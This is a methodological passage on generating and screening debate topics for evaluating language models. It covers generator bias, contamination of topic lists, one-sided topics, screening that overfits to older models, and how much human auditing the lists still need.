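A direct test for bias in debate topics would have two models each write 100 topics and then debate all 200. If each does better on its own topics, the generators are biased. Suppose the models are evenly matched, 39% of topics are decided, and a tie counts as half a win. The gap between a model's scores on the two lists then has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so it must reach nearly 9 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 30 topics each, it must reach about 16. It's easier to exclude models from the contestants' families from writing topics, though this may not remove all bias. When GPT-4.1 wrote and judged a test for three open models from other companies, it ranked one of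 them, Qwen3-32B, lower than Gemini and Claude did on tests they wrote and judged themselves.

### Topics that models have seen before

Almost every good debate topic has appeared online, so the web searches that reveal leaked exam questions aren't much use here. Competing models have all been trained on many arguments about school uniforms, for example. Familiarity becomes unfair when one model has also been trained on the topic list, or on transcripts that show the judge's preferences.

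In the closest experiment, Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions. Against DeepSeek V3, the trained model won 26% of debates when defending the official answer, up from 22%, but 6% when attacking it, down from 12%. With 50 questions, these are changes of two or three debates. They also trained the model on answers rather than arguments, so the experiment doesn't show what training on debate transcripts would do.

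To test whether a model has practiced on familiar topics, an organizer can pair each one with a fresh topic on the same subject. For example, a general question about tolls could be paired with a question about a toll that a city proposed last week. If one model does much better on the familiar topics, and the gap is larger than the gaps between random halves of the list, that model has probably practiced on them.

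Contamination of a human benchmark can also make a good generated list look bad. In the *Silencer* experiments, some models did relatively worse on most generated tests than on the human benchmark. Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination that had inflated those models' scores on the human benchmark. If a fresh generated list and an old public list give different results for one particular model, the old list may be contaminated.

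### Topics with only one defensible side

In self-play, the second side won 16 to 0 on both "Is there really a Santa Claus?" and "Should fighting be allowed in hockey?" Many hockey fans defend fighting, but no informed adult believes in Santa. Self-play results don't distinguish topics with one defensible answer from topics on which language models happen to agree. A person can usually tell them apart in seconds by asking whether informed people hold both positions.

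Models can do some of this checking. Tan and colleagues had three models judge whether each mathematics problem was clear, solvable and relevant. People then reviewed all 1,616 cases in which the models disagreed and overturned the majority's decision in 26.2% of them, so it is worth having a person review split votes.

A unanimous vote can also be wrong. In the flat-Earth debate that Miyaguchi and Johnston described, all six model judges passed a reply that argued for the wrong side. People should also check some unanimous decisions, particularly on topics where models tend to share an opinion.

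If only one side of a topic is defensible, a different question on the same subject may still work. For example, "Do vaccines cause autism?" could be replaced with "Should schools admit unvaccinated children?"

### How screening can fit the wrong models

Suppose an organizer tests 400 candidate topics on six models, which form 15 pairs, and keeps the 100 topics that separate the most pairs. Assume that every candidate would separate 39% of pairs in the long run, so no topic is better than another. By luck alone, the chosen 100 will appear to separate about 55% of pairs. With new models, they will separate 39% again, so the thousands of debates used to select them will have worked no better than picking topics at random.

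Real topics differ, so some of the apparent gain will be genuine, but research on shortening benchmarks suggests that it can easily vanish. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that used some models' results to choose a small set of questions, then used those questions to predict other models' scores on the full benchmark. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

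| Method | Model families not used in choosing | Models newer than those used |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| ZipBench | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| Anchor Points | 7.26 | 8.23 |
| BestRand | 1.70 | 1.73 |

ZipBench, TinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points group questions by how earlier models answered them, and all three did worse than a random sample. BestRand, the same study's own method, relies much less on past results. It draws 128 random sets of questions and keeps the one on which five models' average scores best match their scores on a larger pool. This suggests choosing a representative set of topics rather than the topics with the most extreme results.

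The original *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reported better results, with predictions that remained accurate for models released over the following three to six months. This may be partly because Ling and colleagues used only five models to choose questions in their main experiments, and they found that such methods improved with more. But Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that predictions were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those the methods had learned from.

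Screening can also be unfair to particular model families. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that removing questions one model already answered correctly made other models built from the same pretrained model fall several places in the ranking, except for those already at the bottom. Debate screening doesn't remove questions for being easy, but using one family's self-play debates to screen topics could introduce a similar bias.

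All of these experiments selected questions with known answers, so the size of the effect for debate topics is unknown. The remedy is the same in either case, which is to screen on some models and test on others:

1. Screen the candidates with older models from several families.
2. Draw a second list of equal length at random from the unscreened candidates, with the same mix of subjects.
3. Run both lists on newer models, including a family that took no part in the screening.
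4. Use the screened list only if it separates the new models more often and its halves agree better.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose among whole benchmarks using results from older models, then tested the choice on later models, with four cutoff dates between July 2024 and January 2026. In a separate check, it held out each model family in turn.

The test needs repeating as models improve, but it can be small. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from older models' results plus a few scores for the new model. The typical error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Some of that drop is automatic, because known scores counted as zero error. But the paper also found that a few results from the new model helped more than adding more old models. For debates, this suggests that running about 20 topics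 on each new generation is better than screening the list again with old models.

#### What screening removes

Screening also changes the mix of subjects in a list. If Moniri and colleagues had dropped their eight shut-outs, they would have lost alternative energy, obesity and medical aid in dying, but kept homework, school uniforms, dress codes and college. The new ranking might be more precise, but it would rest more on arguments about education.

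To prevent this, the organizer can screen within each subject and replace a rejected topic with another from the same subject. For example, "Is obesity a disease?" could be replaced with a question about whether public health services should spend more on weight-loss drugs or on prevention. If no topic in an important subject passes, it's better to keep an uneven topic than to drop the subject, because swapping sides still protects against unfairness and the only drawback is more ties.

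### How much people still need to do

One reason to have people write topics is that they can judge which ones are relevant. A hospital choosing a model to help staff prepare for ethics meetings needs different topics from a school debating club, and its staff know which disputes come up. People also notice when a question about suicide or a local conflict is needlessly hurtful, or when its wording assumes that one group is to blame. Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. A company that rejects a model because of a ranking should be able to justify the topics with more than the fact that a generator chose them.

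Writing topics by hand costs little compared with running the debates, so saving money is a weak reason to generate them automatically. Automation is easier to justify when an organizer needs a new private list every month, or lists in 20 languages.

Even then, people can set the criteria and audit the results without writing each topic. If an auditor reads 60 randomly chosen candidates and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 5%, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Models can also narrow down what people need to read. Tan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to settle 37,056 disagreements among the model judges in their second task, feedback on student essays. People reviewed 5,000 cases in which Sonnet had overruled the majority and agreed with Sonnet 96% of the time.

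However, auditing topics one at a time doesn't reveal what is missing. Even if every computation problem in the mathematics study were clear, solvable and relevant, the collection would still contain hardly any problems about analyzing an argument. People therefore need to decide on the subjects and kinds of dispute before generating topics, and then review the list as a whole.

A final list of 100 topics is short enough to check without sampling. At a minute per topic, one person can read it in under two hours, and a second person with different political views can do the same. Sampling makes more sense for the hundreds of candidates discarded during screening, where the organizer can use it to check whether screening is removing an important subject. After the evaluation, the organizer can publish the coverage plan, the rejected topics with reasons, and the names of the people who approved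 the list.
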